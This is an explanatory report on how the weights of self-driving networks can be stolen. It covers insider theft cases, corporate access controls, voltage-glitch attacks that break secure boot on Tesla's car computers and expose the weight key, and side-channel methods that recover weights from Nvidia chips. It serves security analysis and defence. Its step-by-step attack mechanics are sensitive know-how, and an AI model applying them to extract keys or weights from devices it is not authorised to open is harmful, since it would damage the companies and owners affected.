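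### Why a theft of weights might never reach a court

The charges in these cases do not cover everything the engineers took. Zhang downloaded a great deal, but prosecutors needed only one document. Levandowski was convicted over one document, although Waymo alleged that he downloaded 14,000. Prosecutors choose material that a jury can understand and that the owner can clearly identify. An archive described as "source code" may also contain weights, because some teams store the two together.

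Most of these thefts also took place between 2015 and 2021, when engineers still wrote much of a driving system by hand. With end-to-end networks, more of the driving now depends on the weights, so a thief today might take those instead.

Stolen weights are harder to recognise than stolen code. Valeo's engineers knew their own code at a glance, but nobody could identify a network by looking at its weights. An outsider who reads the weights from his own car never appears in the maker's logs. Even a company that discovers a theft may keep quiet, because a lawsuit would reveal to customers and investors that it lost its most valuable file. If each theft of weights had a 1 in 20 chance of leading to a public case, the chance that ten independent thefts had led to none would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

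Insiders at general AI companies have also taken documents. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade secret theft. He had copied thousands of internal documents into a notes app and uploaded them as PDFs to a personal computer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

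### Access rights, logs and limits on copying

Companies start by limiting who can open which data. According to Foley & Lardner's *USA v. Wang* (2023), a law firm article, Apple kept its sensitive data in separate databases, trained project members in secrecy and reviewed its access logs periodically. The Taipei Times (2018) reported that about 5,000 of Apple's 135,000 employees had clearance to know about the car project and 2,700, or 2% of the workforce, could open its databases. Prosecutors accused three of the 5,000 of thefts that came to light within about nine months. At that rate, a group of 50 would average 0.03 accusations over the same period. Giving fewer people access may therefore help more than another hour of secrecy training.

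Valeo's controls were stricter than most. Its employees needed an access card and passwords, its computers blocked USB storage by default, and only people who worked on a program could open its source code. Employees could not share files outside the company from the common drive, but they could do so from their personal work folders after confirming a warning, because ordinary business required it. Moniruzzaman used this exception. The later audit showed that he removed his private account's access 17 minutes after the download. Valeo therefore had the records needed to detect the theft for almost 11 months before anyone recognised it. An automatic block on transfers of that size to private accounts might have stopped him.

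Limits on bulk copying don't protect all training assets equally. The 204 petabytes that Nvidia's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would record in a year would take nearly 13 years to copy at 500 megabytes per second. A thief would have to take only part of it, and the most valuable part is the small set of rare scenes that the company has already picked out. All the code stolen from Valeo would take 12 seconds to copy at the same speed. Engineers also routinely copy a whole code repository to their own computers to work on it, so an alarm based only on volume would go off all the time. A better alarm compares each person's activity with their past behaviour and current task. It would have flagged Zhang's last three days, but it might miss a thief who copies a little every week.

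Limiting how much data each user can copy from a server per day protects the weights of driving networks less well than those of the largest models in data centres, because driving networks have to be small enough to run in a car. With a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, a 10-gigabyte driving network would take ten days to copy, while a language model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would take more than five years.

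Saved intermediate versions need the same protection as the final weights. During training, a company regularly saves the network so that training can resume after a fault. A complete save often includes two running averages for every weight, which the training program uses to choose the size of its next correction. At four bytes per number, the weights and averages for a network with 10 billion weights take up 120 gigabytes. A thief with this file and suitable data could continue the training where the owner stopped. A version from late in the training may also drive almost as well as the final one, so protecting the release version achieves little if old copies remain on other servers.

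### Labelling contractors, cloud computers and new employees

Labelling often takes the data outside the company. A developer can divide the images among several contractors, remove locations and dates, and combine the finished labels on its own servers. If ten contractors each hold a tenth of the images and each has an independent 3% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Splitting the work makes the loss of all the images very unlikely but makes a small leak more likely than with one contractor. It doesn't protect the labelling rules if every contractor needs all of them. The developer can give each contractor only the rules for its part of the work, such as traffic lights or pedestrians, and keep the rarest scenes for its own staff.

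Many developers train on computers rented from a cloud provider. Ordinary encryption protects the files in storage and in transit, but the computers have to decrypt them for training. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by processing them in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that the main operating system cannot read or alter. Some recent data-centre GPUs offer a similar protected mode.

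Before any data arrives, the machine produces a signed report of its hardware and the software it has loaded. The developer's key server checks the report and releases the decryption key only if both match the approved configuration. An administrator at the cloud provider then can't simply read the data or weights from memory. The developer's own engineer can still take them if the approved software allows him to save a copy. The developer can require a second person to approve each change to that software, though this slows a team that runs new experiments every day.

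Checks on people leaving a company often depend on their honesty. Moniruzzaman signed a checklist confirming that he had returned all of Valeo's documents, equipment and data. Apple cut off Zhang's access when he resigned, but he had already downloaded files. A company can instead review an employee's activity over the previous months as soon as they give notice. This would work less well against someone like Wang, who allegedly took the source code long before he left.

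Companies also have a reason to check new hires, because an engineer who brings in stolen code can expose them to a lawsuit. Bot Auto, which employed 30 to 40 former TuSimple staff, had new employees certify that they would not use confidential information from earlier employers. It also said that its system did not accept USB drives and set off an alarm if anyone tried to upload or download in bulk. Hou gave the dispute between Tesla and Xpeng as one reason for this caution. The company described these measures in a lawsuit where it needed to look careful, but a ban on outside code is easier to enforce than a promise to forget what one learned in a previous job.

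### RAND's security levels

RAND published a scale in 2024 for judging how well a company protects its weights. Each of the five levels corresponds to the attackers that a company should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
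| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state cyber units on a standard operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The engineers in the cases above belong at level 3, even though most seem to have acted alone and spent almost nothing, because their jobs already gave them access that an outsider would have to pay for. To protect weights against such people, RAND recommends keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and having staff run the network through a restricted interface that doesn't let them copy the weights.

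A driving company will find it harder to protect its network weights than a company that runs a chatbot in its own data centre. The engineers who compile the network for the car's chip need the whole weights file, and test cars carry copies onto public roads. A supplier may also have to give the compiled network to a carmaker for testing, and then depends on the carmaker's security as well as its own.

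RAND designed the scale for weights, so a high level doesn't mean that a company's recordings, labels or labelling rules are equally safe. The scale also assumes that the owner controls the computers that hold the weights, but the company's access logs don't cover the copy in a customer's car. Even if a company reached level 4 in its data centre, a state laboratory could get the compiled weights by buying one of its cars. The company's internal controls would still protect the original weights, the saved versions and the training assets, which aren't in the car.

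## Can the weights be read out of a car's computer?

Outsiders obtained and analysed the network files from Tesla's earlier driving computers. Tesla encrypts the weights on its fourth-generation computer, HW4, but researchers in Berlin found they could recover the key. Nobody appears to have published the decrypted weights. Tesla is the most useful case because outsiders have documented both how its protection works and how it failed.

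### How secure boot works

Anyone who has a car's computer on a workbench can rewrite the storage chips on its circuit board. The computer therefore can't assume that a program it finds there came from the maker. Secure boot is a start-up chain in which each program checks the next one for a valid signature before running it. Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, in *Glitching AP4*, an undated conference talk, describe the chain in HW4. It begins on a small security processor, separate from the main processors that run the driving software:

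1. The security processor runs a short program that is part of the chip itself. Nobody can rewrite it, including Tesla.
2. This program reads Tesla's root certificate, a file with a public key in it, from a storage chip. It computes the file's hash, a short number that changes if anything in the file changes, and compares it with the correct hash, which is fixed in the chip.
3. If the two match, the program uses the root certificate to check a second certificate, and the second certificate to check the key with which Tesla signs its firmware.
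4. With that signing key, it checks a first loader program from storage and runs it. The first loader checks and runs a second one.
5. The loaders check the programs for the other processors, including the Linux operating system on the main ones.

The chip permanently holds only one short number, so Tesla can replace its signing keys without making new chips. But the later checks protect the computer only if the comparison in step 2 is correct. If an attacker writes his own root certificate and programs he has signed to the storage chip, the hashes normally differ and the computer stops. If the comparison goes wrong, however, the computer accepts the attacker's public key as Tesla's. The later checks then approve his programs because their signatures match his key, so he doesn't need to forge Tesla's signature.

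Fault injection can make a chip get the comparison wrong. A chip works in time with a clock, and its transistors switch more slowly when the voltage falls. If the voltage drops very briefly, a result may not be ready when the next step begins, and the chip may use a wrong value or skip an instruction. A check often ends in a single instruction that sends the chip to an error routine if the values differ. The instructions for the successful case come directly after it, so a chip that skips it carries on as if the values had matched.

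The danger is old. Makers of smartcards began to protect their chips against it around 2000, as Bittner and colleagues point out.

### Tesla's computers with Nvidia chips

The first well-documented break-in used software flaws and needed no fault injection. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes an attack on a Model S with Autopilot 2.5, a computer based on Nvidia chips. The Chinese laboratory, which had altered a Tesla's firmware in 2016, could remotely gain root access, meaning full control of the operating system. Tesla fixed the flaws in 2018. The firmware was not encrypted, and the researchers could open the file describing the layers of the rain-detection network.

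The researchers still treated the network as a black box. Tesla had converted the network's calculations to 8-bit numbers and compiled some layers of its own design into machine code, which is hard to interpret. The researchers instead fed altered pictures into the running network and recorded its outputs. Barely visible changes raised its estimate of the probability of rain from 0.01 to 0.82, and the wipers started. In a separate test, a few small stickers on the road led the car into the oncoming lane. To deceive a network, an attacker may therefore need only to control a computer that runs it, without extracting the weights.

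*NN Changes in V9 (2018.39.7)*, a post by the hobbyist jimmy_d on a forum for Tesla owners, analysed the neural network files in two versions of Tesla's software. He estimated that version 8 had about 26 million weights for each of two front cameras. Version 9 used a single weight file for all eight cameras, with about five times as many weights as the comparable part of version 8. Tesla Motors Club's *Tesla's New Autopilot Neural Net is a 'Monster'* (2018) reported his findings that October.

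He published his analysis but not the weights, and warned that his estimates might contain errors. But the files had clearly left Tesla's control. At one byte per weight, the two camera networks in version 8 would take up 52 megabytes, about 1/200 the size of Tesla's current 10-billion-weight network.

Bittner and colleagues then showed that the secure boot of the Nvidia chip in these computers, the Tegra X2, was also weak. They tested a module that Nvidia sells to developers, not a Tesla. The chip contains a hidden loader that Nvidia uses for testing. In products for sale, fuses (tiny connections that the factory can permanently burn through) disable this loader. A voltage drop at the right moment made the chip misread its fuses and start the loader, which ran any program with a correct checksum.

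The first success took about eight hours of automatic trials. Once the researchers knew the right moment, they needed less than ten seconds. They read out the chip's built-in code and keys and decrypted the next program in the chain. They concluded that an attacker could then decrypt the programs a carmaker had added.

A later discovery made the voltage drop unnecessary. Katze (2025), in *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, described a flaw in the Tegra X2's built-in code for recovering a device over USB. She started with a headset, then showed that the attack also works on Tesla's Autopilot 2 and 2.5. Red Hot Cyber explains that Nvidia can't remove the flaw with a software update because it is in the silicon. The discovery changed little for Tesla's weights, since outsiders already had the files from that period. It matters more to makers of other products with this chip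 who relied on secure boot to hide their networks.

### The attacks on Tesla's own chips

In 2019 Tesla replaced the Nvidia chips with its own and began to encrypt the computer's storage. Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob, doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin, presented an attack on this third generation of the computer in December 2023. According to their summary for the Chaos Computer Club, which organises an annual hacker congress, they used a voltage drop to gain root access and extracted program code, user data and the unique key that the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers.

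The students had bought the circuit board from a scrap dealer, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla’s autopilot mode*. Their tools cost around 600 euros, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Chaos Computer Club Congress*. But Keysight's *Security Highlight* reports that the team spent several months getting the voltage drop right, and that they could not read some of the data because it was encrypted.

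Keysight called the method basic, said any professional hardware laboratory should be able to repeat it, and was surprised that the chip had no protection against it. The company sells equipment for such tests, so it has an interest in making the danger look common. But the resources used support its view, since the attack took three people some months and 600 euros' worth of tools. That is far below the ten people and $1 million that RAND assumes for attackers at level 3 of its scale, and a competing carmaker could easily afford it.

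An outside hacker known as greentheonly, who has taken Tesla's computers apart for years, noted some security improvements in an early look at the fourth-generation board, Electrek reported. The Berlin team, now working with the independent researcher Oleg Drokin, found that their earlier attack still worked on it with few changes. The preparation took more work, but they saw no new countermeasure against voltage drops.

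In 60,083 attempts over half an hour, the chip accepted the foreign certificate 292 times, or once in about 206 attempts. At 33.38 attempts a second, that is one success every 6.2 seconds on average. The researchers recorded no false positives.

All these attempts were on one chip. With 292 successes, the rate for that chip is probably accurate to within about 12%, but other chips of the same design could be easier or harder to disturb. Even if another chip were a hundred times harder to disturb, a thief would wait only about ten minutes on average for a success.

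### How Tesla encrypts the weights

Controlling the main operating system on HW4 is not enough to read the weights. The main processors download the weights in encrypted form and never receive the key unencrypted. Tesla's servers send this key, which Kühnapfel and colleagues call the weight encryption key, separately in an encrypted and signed message. The main processors pass the message to a small safety processor, which checks Tesla's signature and decrypts the key with the help of the security processor.

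The encryption of this message relies on a secret that the server and the car can each calculate without sending it. Both start from the same public point G on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together by a fixed rule. Adding G to itself a times gives the point aG. This is quick to calculate, but working out a from aG is practically impossible if a is large enough. The car has a secret number a and a public key A = aG. For each message the server picks a new secret number r and sends along the point R = rG. Then both sides can calculate the same point:

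rA = r(aG) = a(rG) = aR

Someone who intercepts the message sees only A and R, and can't derive the shared point from them. The server computes an ordinary encryption key from the shared point and encrypts the weight key with it. The car computes the same key and decrypts the weight key. A short tag, which also depends on the shared point, lets the car detect any change to the message.

The safety processor then re-encrypts the weight key with a key unique to that chip and saves it in flash storage, so the car can start without contacting Tesla. To run the network, the main processors load the encrypted weights into protected memory, and the safety processor recovers the weight key and has the weights decrypted there. According to Kühnapfel and colleagues, the decrypted weights never leave the accelerator's secure memory. Since the whole network doesn't fit inside the accelerator cores, that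 secure memory presumably includes a part of main memory that the main processors can't read.

This scheme would have kept the weights from someone with Keen Lab's access, because a flaw in the main operating system exposes only encrypted weights. The Berlin attack begins on the security processor, before any other processor has started. The attacker can then replace the programs on all the others, including the one that handles the weight key.

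### Which keys the researchers could recover

Kühnapfel and colleagues sorted the computer's keys by whether an attacker could extract them:

| Key | What it does | Can an attacker extract it? |
|---|---|---|
| Board key | Identifies the computer to Tesla's servers | Yes |
| Weight encryption key | Decrypts the weights | Yes |
| Storage key | Encrypts the flash storage | Perhaps (the researchers added a question mark) |
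| The chip's root key | Serves as the source of other keys | Apparently not |
| The chip's own encryption and authentication keys | Protect the saved copy of the weight key, among other things | Apparently not |

The difference is where the computer holds each key while using it. The root key goes from permanent memory straight into a key slot, a store inside the chip's encryption circuit. A program can have the circuit encrypt data with the key in a slot, but it can't read the key. The board key and the weight key pass through the ordinary memory of one of the small processors, where an attacker who controls that processor can copy them. The storage key seems to pass through memory only once, when the computer is first set up, which may explain the question mark. The researchers advise makers to handle keys in slots wherever possible.

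The safe root key only partly protects the weights. It prevents a thief from calculating all of the computer's keys on his own machine, but he can still have the chip decrypt its saved copy of the weight key, as it does on every normal start, and read the decrypted key from memory.

A thief who has recovered the key also needs the encrypted weights, which he can copy from the computer he controls. He then has to decrypt them and work out how Tesla's compiler arranged them for a chip that nobody else sells. Kühnapfel and colleagues warned that their attack threatens Tesla's intellectual property, "especially weights", but their talk shows no decrypted weights. Nobody else appears to have published any from Tesla's third- or fourth-generation computers.

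The absence of published weights is only weak evidence that nobody has obtained them. A competitor who had decrypted the file would keep quiet, and a researcher who published it would risk a lawsuit. The remaining steps are laborious, but none requires breaking a cipher. Tesla would be prudent to assume that a capable laboratory can read the weights in any HW4 car.

How far the damage from one opened computer spreads depends on whether all cars share a weight key, which Kühnapfel and colleagues don't specify. With a shared key, Tesla could encrypt each version once and send the same file to every car, but a key extracted from one scrapped car would decrypt the file from any other. With separate keys, Tesla would have to encrypt 10 gigabytes anew for every car, and a thief would still get a complete network, because each car contains one. Changing the key with every update wouldn't stop the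 thief for long, because he could extract each new key from the computer he had already opened, as long as Tesla's servers continued to supply it. Tesla could stop sending updates to that computer if it found out which one it was.

### What makers have changed since

Tesla can't correct the built-in code of the HW4 chips it has already sold. It could change later programs to put the weight key in a slot and never in ordinary memory, but an attacker who has taken over the security processor can replace those programs with his own. The change would help only if the encryption circuit itself blocked every program from reading the key.

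New chips can have better protection. Nvidia confirmed the attack on the Tegra X2 and told Bittner and colleagues that all its newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures, but the researchers did not test these. Nvidia has patented a circuit in which parts of a chip with separate power supplies monitor each other's voltage and raise an alarm if a voltage drops. Nvidia evidently knew about the problem early. Leaked code for a revised version of the X2's predecessor already contained most of the known software defences, but the X2 had none of them.

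One of these defences is to run every important check twice. If each check on HW4 failed independently at the measured rate, an attacker would need 206 × 206, or about 42,000, attempts. At the same speed, the average wait would rise from six seconds to 21 minutes. A third check would raise it to three days, which is still practical for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. The gain could be much smaller, because a single drop may disturb two checks that run close together.

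An alarm circuit can give more protection, especially when combined with repeated checks. Suppose a chip detected every voltage drop and permanently erased its keys after the hundredth. An attacker would still have a 39% chance of succeeding before the keys were erased if the chip made a single check, but only about a 0.2% chance if it made two independent checks. Bittner and colleagues recommend combining detection and redundancy because neither is reliable alone, and they warn that the detector may miss some drops. A carmaker would also have to ensure that a failing battery could not set off the alarm and disable the driving computer.

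For chips already in use, Nvidia suggested making the board harder to work on, for example by covering it with resistant resin or a permanent metal shield. Bittner and colleagues replied that an attacker who wants to open only one device could move the chip to a board of his own. This objection applies to weight theft, because a thief needs to open only one device to get the weights.

Mercedes-Benz used several layers of defence in an immobiliser, the device that stops a car from starting without its key. TROOPERS's *Happy Little Accidents*, the outline of a 2025 conference talk, describes a processor made specially for Mercedes with its own arrangement of contacts, scrambled memory, and hardware that prevents the processor from running code in any memory area that programs can write to. The researchers extracted the firmware by briefly raising the voltage, but they only "almost" broke the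 immobiliser. That is a success for an immobiliser, which has to stop the car from starting, but the same result could be a failure for a perception computer, because a thief only needs to read the weights.

### Secrecy and crash investigations

Besides showing that Tesla's secrets were at risk, the Berlin researchers pointed out in their summary of the 2023 attack that the protection that keeps competitors away from the networks also keeps outsiders away from camera recordings and other data that could help explain a crash. In the later talk, they added that access lets outsiders look for privacy violations and for weaknesses in the networks. They also said that opportunities for such analysis are shrinking.

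Access to the data in a car's computer can matter to crash victims. In April 2019, a Tesla whose driver was using Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo in Florida. The car sent a recording of the collision to Tesla's servers and marked its own copy for deletion. Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* (August 2025) that Tesla told the victims' lawyers for years that it didn't have the data.

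The lawyers then hired greentheonly. In October 2024 he opened a copy of the computer's storage and within minutes found the key data, along with proof that Tesla had received the recording. The data showed that the car had detected a pedestrian at about 116 feet. A jury found Tesla 33% liable and ordered it to pay $243 million, and Tesla said it would appeal. The company said it had been clumsy but hidden nothing, and the judge found insufficient evidence that it had withheld the data on purpose. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that he could not extract the data if the same accident happened today.

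Tesla invites outsiders to look for flaws and pays for those they report. But Posch (2026) notes in *Setting Up Tesla Model 3’s Computer For Bug Hunting* that researchers have to find a car or its computer themselves. The programme is also not meant for lawyers or accident investigators, who need the recordings from one particular car and have no flaw to report.

Strong encryption of the storage protects owners' privacy as well as the manufacturer's secrets. On their scrapped board, the Berlin team found a video that the previous owner's car had deleted but not overwritten. If the storage were open, anyone who bought a used car computer could find such recordings, not only crash investigators.

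Still, Tesla could protect its weights without locking investigators out, because HW4 already uses different keys for the weights and the storage. Tesla could give the owner, or an investigator with a court order, a way to decrypt the recordings without revealing the weight key. Some conflict would remain, because recordings that show what the network detected in each frame are the most useful to investigators, but many thousands of them would also help a competitor train a network to imitate Tesla's. The recordings from a single crash would be of little use for that.

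## Can the weights be worked out from a chip's power use and radio emissions?

Researchers have recovered thousands of weights, all from a network's first layers, by recording the radio emissions of small Nvidia computers made for robots and similar devices. Nobody appears to have recovered a complete trained network of realistic size this way. The method could interest a thief because it works even if the file holding the weights is encrypted. The current an accelerator draws depends slightly on the unencrypted numbers it is processing, and changes in that current produce weak radio waves. Engineers call such a by-product of computing a side channel, and a recording of it during one run of the network a trace.

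### How correlation analysis finds a weight

A chip stores every number as a row of bits, each either one or zero. As a rule of thumb, sending a number along a set of wires takes more power when more of its bits are ones, and overwriting a number in a register, a tiny store beside the arithmetic circuits, takes more power when more bits change.

The thief gives the network pictures he knows and records a trace for each. A convolution window with 27 weights produces 27 products. The chip can't add them all up in one step, so it keeps a running total, called a partial sum:

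sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ × xⱼ

Here xⱼ is an input, wⱼ is its weight and sⱼ is the running total, which starts at zero. Horvath and colleagues explain in the full *BarraCUDA* paper that the attack depends on these intermediate totals. They considered 35,330 possible values for a 16-bit weight. Nobody could try every combination of 27 such weights, but working out the weights one at a time takes fewer than a million guesses.

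Suppose the first weight is a whole number, and the thief knows that it is 3, 5 or 9. He runs the network four times, with 1, 3, 5 and 7 as the first input. For each possible weight he works out the product and counts the ones in it. If the weight is 5 and the input 3, for example, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, which has four ones. He then compares his predictions with the strength of the signal he measured:

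| Input | Ones if the weight is 3 | Ones if it is 5 | Ones if it is 9 | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 41 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 58 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 52 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 49 |
| Correlation with the signal | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.46 | |

The last row shows how closely each column of predictions rises and falls with the signal. With h for a prediction, m for a measurement, and H and M for their averages, the correlation is:

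r = Σ(h − H)(m − M) ÷ √(Σ(h − H)² × Σ(m − M)²)

It is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 if the two are unrelated. The thief concludes that the weight is 5.

He can now calculate the first partial sum in every run and move on to the second weight. In the run where the first input was 3, the total was 15. If the second input was 2 and he guesses a weight of 3, the new total is 21. The register would change from 01111 to 10101, so three bits would flip. He predicts the number of flips in this way for every run and every possible weight, and again keeps the weight that matches best. A wrong weight can make the predictions for later weights wrong too.

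Real traces are much noisier than this example because many other circuits switch at the same time. The number of traces needed grows roughly with 1/r², where r is the correlation for the right weight, so if r falls by half, the thief needs about four times as many.

An attacker needs few recordings of power use, called traces, to recover a weight from a slow, simple chip. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered one 32-bit weight exactly from a microcontroller running at 7.37 million cycles a second. They succeeded in 99% of trials with 171 traces, and in all trials with 263 or more. They had first recorded 50,000 traces with known weights to learn what signal each number of binary ones produces. They used the same board for this as for the attack, whereas a thief would have to practise on a different one. The network had only 67 weights, and a chip this slow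 could not run a driving network.

Potluri and Koushanfar found in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, that nearly two thirds of the published work dealt with hardware of this simple kind, which performs one calculation at a time. Most commercial accelerators perform many calculations at once.

### Weights from Nvidia's Jetson boards

BarraCUDA was the first attack to recover weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. Horvath and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. They attacked two Nvidia boards, the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano. Both were running EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier with about 5.3 million weights, roughly as many as the small drone detector described earlier.

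The researchers removed the heat sink, cooled the chip with a fan and held a small radio probe between capacitors in the power supply beside the chip. They assumed that the thief knows the architecture, which is realistic because the design may be published and each layer also shows up as a separate block in the trace.

They also used an identical board on which they could load their own weights. They read the compiled program to learn the order in which it adds the products. Then they recorded some traces with one weight fixed and others with that weight changing at random. The points where the two sets differed showed where in the trace to look for that weight.

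| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Number format of the weights | 16-bit floating-point | 8-bit integer |
| Weights and biases recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Layers they came from | 2 | 1 |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record the traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The Orin Nano adds four products to the total in a single step, and the thief sees only the result. A single 8-bit weight should be easier to find than a 16-bit one, since it has only 256 possible values, but he would have to guess four weights together, which gives 4.3 billion combinations. He can avoid this by setting three of the four inputs to zero. That is easy in the first layer, where the inputs are pixels of a picture he chose, but harder in later layers, whose inputs are the results of earlier ones.

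A thief who needs a practice board can buy a Jetson and load it with weights. To practise on Tesla's HW4, though, the thief would first have to take control of a second HW4 computer, and someone who can do that can probably read the weight key directly.

### How long a whole network would take

At six minutes per weight, extracting the 5.3 million weights of EfficientNet-B0 would take one machine 530,000 hours, or about 60 years. The windows in a layer don't depend on one another, so the work can be split among many machines. A thousand GPUs would finish in 22 days. At 13 cents an hour per GPU, the price implied by the BarraCUDA talk, that would cost about $69,000. Horvath and colleagues lacked the computers for a full extraction but thought a well-funded company or state could carry one out.

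At the same rate, working out the 10 billion weights of a network in a current car would take a billion GPU hours and cost $130 million, half of what Momenta spent on all its research in 2025. By the estimate given earlier, XPeng's final training run for a network nearly as large costs less than $1 million. Even with the cost of data and failed experiments added to that, a competitor would be unlikely to choose this way of getting a network. Recording the signals would be easier. If one run takes 99 milliseconds, as with Alpamayo-R1, 20 million runs take 23 days, which is feasible for someone who owns the car.

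These estimates assume that every layer is as easy to read as the first two. Horvath and colleagues expected that deeper layers would not need more traces, because their method assumes nothing about a layer's inputs. Three of them later worked on a study that found that deeper layers do need more traces.

### Chips that do many calculations at once

Parallel computing makes weights harder to steal because each weight's signal mixes with those of all the others in use at that moment. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a reconfigurable chip, using a row of units that each multiply the same input by a different weight. With one unit, about 20,000 traces of the whole chip's power use revealed the weight. With eight, some wrong guesses matched the signal better than any of the correct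 weights did, even with 100,000 traces. In a simulation with no noise beyond the mixed signals, the attack stopped working at about 15 units.

More traces would not necessarily help. All the units in this design process the same input, so the other units' power use rises and falls with that of the unit under attack. If they were processing unrelated inputs, their signals would average out over many runs. Each of Tesla's accelerator cores has 9,216 units, but the result may not carry over directly to a chip that distributes its inputs differently.

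The limit applies to measurements of the whole chip. A thief can hold a small probe over one part of the chip to pick up signals from fewer units, and can also exploit the parallel calculations. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole tables of numbers and that larger networks rely on. A Tensor Core multiplies each weight by 16 inputs at once, so the researchers predicted the bit flips in all 16 results together instead of treating 15 of them as noise.

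This method recovered all 288 8-bit weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives two averages for the number of traces needed per weight, 100,000 and 300,000. Both are below the millions needed for BarraCUDA, even though the chip was running faster than in that attack. For one weight, combining the signals from three moments in each trace reduced the number to about 10,000. The method still required choosing inputs so that each result depended on only one unknown weight.

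Choosing inputs in this way doesn't work on a language model, because the model replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers before the first calculation. The same should be true of the language model part of driving networks built around one, such as Alpamayo.

The Kraken researchers also tried to pick up weights from a distance. They placed an antenna one metre from an Nvidia RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, with a pane of glass in between. The card was running Llama 3.2, a language model with about a billion weights. They used two million traces to try to identify one weight in each of three tables, assuming they already knew the seven weights that the chip processes with it. That left 5,106 possible values. The correct value ranked first in one table, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. Some information about the weights can therefore be picked up from a metre away, but the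 researchers say that nobody can yet make practical use of it, so a thief can't yet copy a car's network this way.

A maker that adapts a free network may have only a small share of its weights to protect. LoRA, a common way to adapt such a network, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. A thief who recognises the free network can download it and then needs to recover only the additional weights. If these made up 0.1% of a 10-billion-weight network, the thief would need to recover 10 million weights.

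### Why deep, trained networks are harder

The most serious doubts come from Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, a study published in November. Three of its authors had worked on both BarraCUDA and Kraken, so they had no obvious interest in making the attacks look weak. They simulated a thief with perfect equipment, who can read from each trace exactly how many bits flipped at every step. Such a thief needs fewer than ten traces to find the key of AES, the most common encryption method. Neural networks took far more, even when he wanted only a working copy:

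| Network | Layers with weights | Weights | Noise-free traces for a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same number of weights, so the difference seems to come from depth. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 used 2,400 GPU hours, worth over $5,000. ResNet-18 is more than ten years old and small by today's standards. The reasoning part of Alpamayo 1 alone has 36 blocks, each with several layers.

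Later layers are harder to copy partly because the data become less varied as they pass through the network. A correlation can separate two guesses about a weight only if they lead to different predictions, which requires varied inputs. The first layer receives pixels of every brightness. Later layers discard whatever doesn't matter for the task, so two very different photographs of trucks produce increasingly similar numbers. Negative results also become zero, so some weights have an input of zero in nearly every trace, and nearly every guess about such a weight leads to the same predicted total. In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for an approximate copy of the second layer, but the third took 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000.

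A thief can counter some of this. Qaiss and colleagues got better results with real photographs than with the random pixels used in earlier attacks. They also looked for the position in the picture where a convolution's inputs varied most. With 40,000 traces, the attack on VGG-11 succeeded when they chose the best position for each weight but failed when they always used the same one.

The other cause is rounding. A 16-bit floating-point number holds only about three significant digits. Suppose two neighbouring guesses for a weight give products of 0.0312 and 0.0318. Early in the sum, adding them to a total of 0.124 gives 0.155 and 0.156 after rounding, so the thief can tell the guesses apart. Later, adding either to a total of 85.2 still gives 85.2. The chip's register then holds the same bits for both guesses, so no measurement of it can distinguish them. In the simulations, the right weight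 and its nearest neighbour gave the same total in about a quarter of runs for the first weight in a sum and about half for the second. For weights late in a long sum, the share approached 100%.

BarraCUDA's test conditions hid some of these difficulties. Its target network had random weights between −5 and 5. In a simulation of such a network, the numbers grew too large for the 16-bit format from the fourth layer on. BarraCUDA also used the correct earlier weights when working out each new one, so mistakes could not build up.

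Qaiss and colleagues recreated these conditions and added noise until the results resembled BarraCUDA's. With 12.24 million traces, they got 86% of the weights right in the first layer and 76% in the second. Then they switched to a trained network and real pictures, and let each mistake affect the estimates of later weights. With the same noise and number of traces, they got only 33.9% of the first layer's weights right and 1.7% of the second's. This suggests that recovering even the first layer of a trained network takes well over 10 million traces when the noise is realistic. The 60-year estimate for EfficientNet-B0 is therefore probably far too low for equipment like BarraCUDA's.

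Better measurements could change this. The simulation's noise matches that of the older attack, and Kraken needed perhaps a tenth as many traces as that attack. The study also covers only floating-point numbers. Many vehicle networks use 8-bit integers, and a chip that adds up their products in a 32-bit register, as the Orin Nano does, loses nothing to rounding. Qaiss and colleagues accept that integer networks may be easier to attack but did not test any. Variety would still fall in the deep layers of such networks, and on some chips an attacker would still have to guess four weights at once.

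### Why a working copy is easier to get

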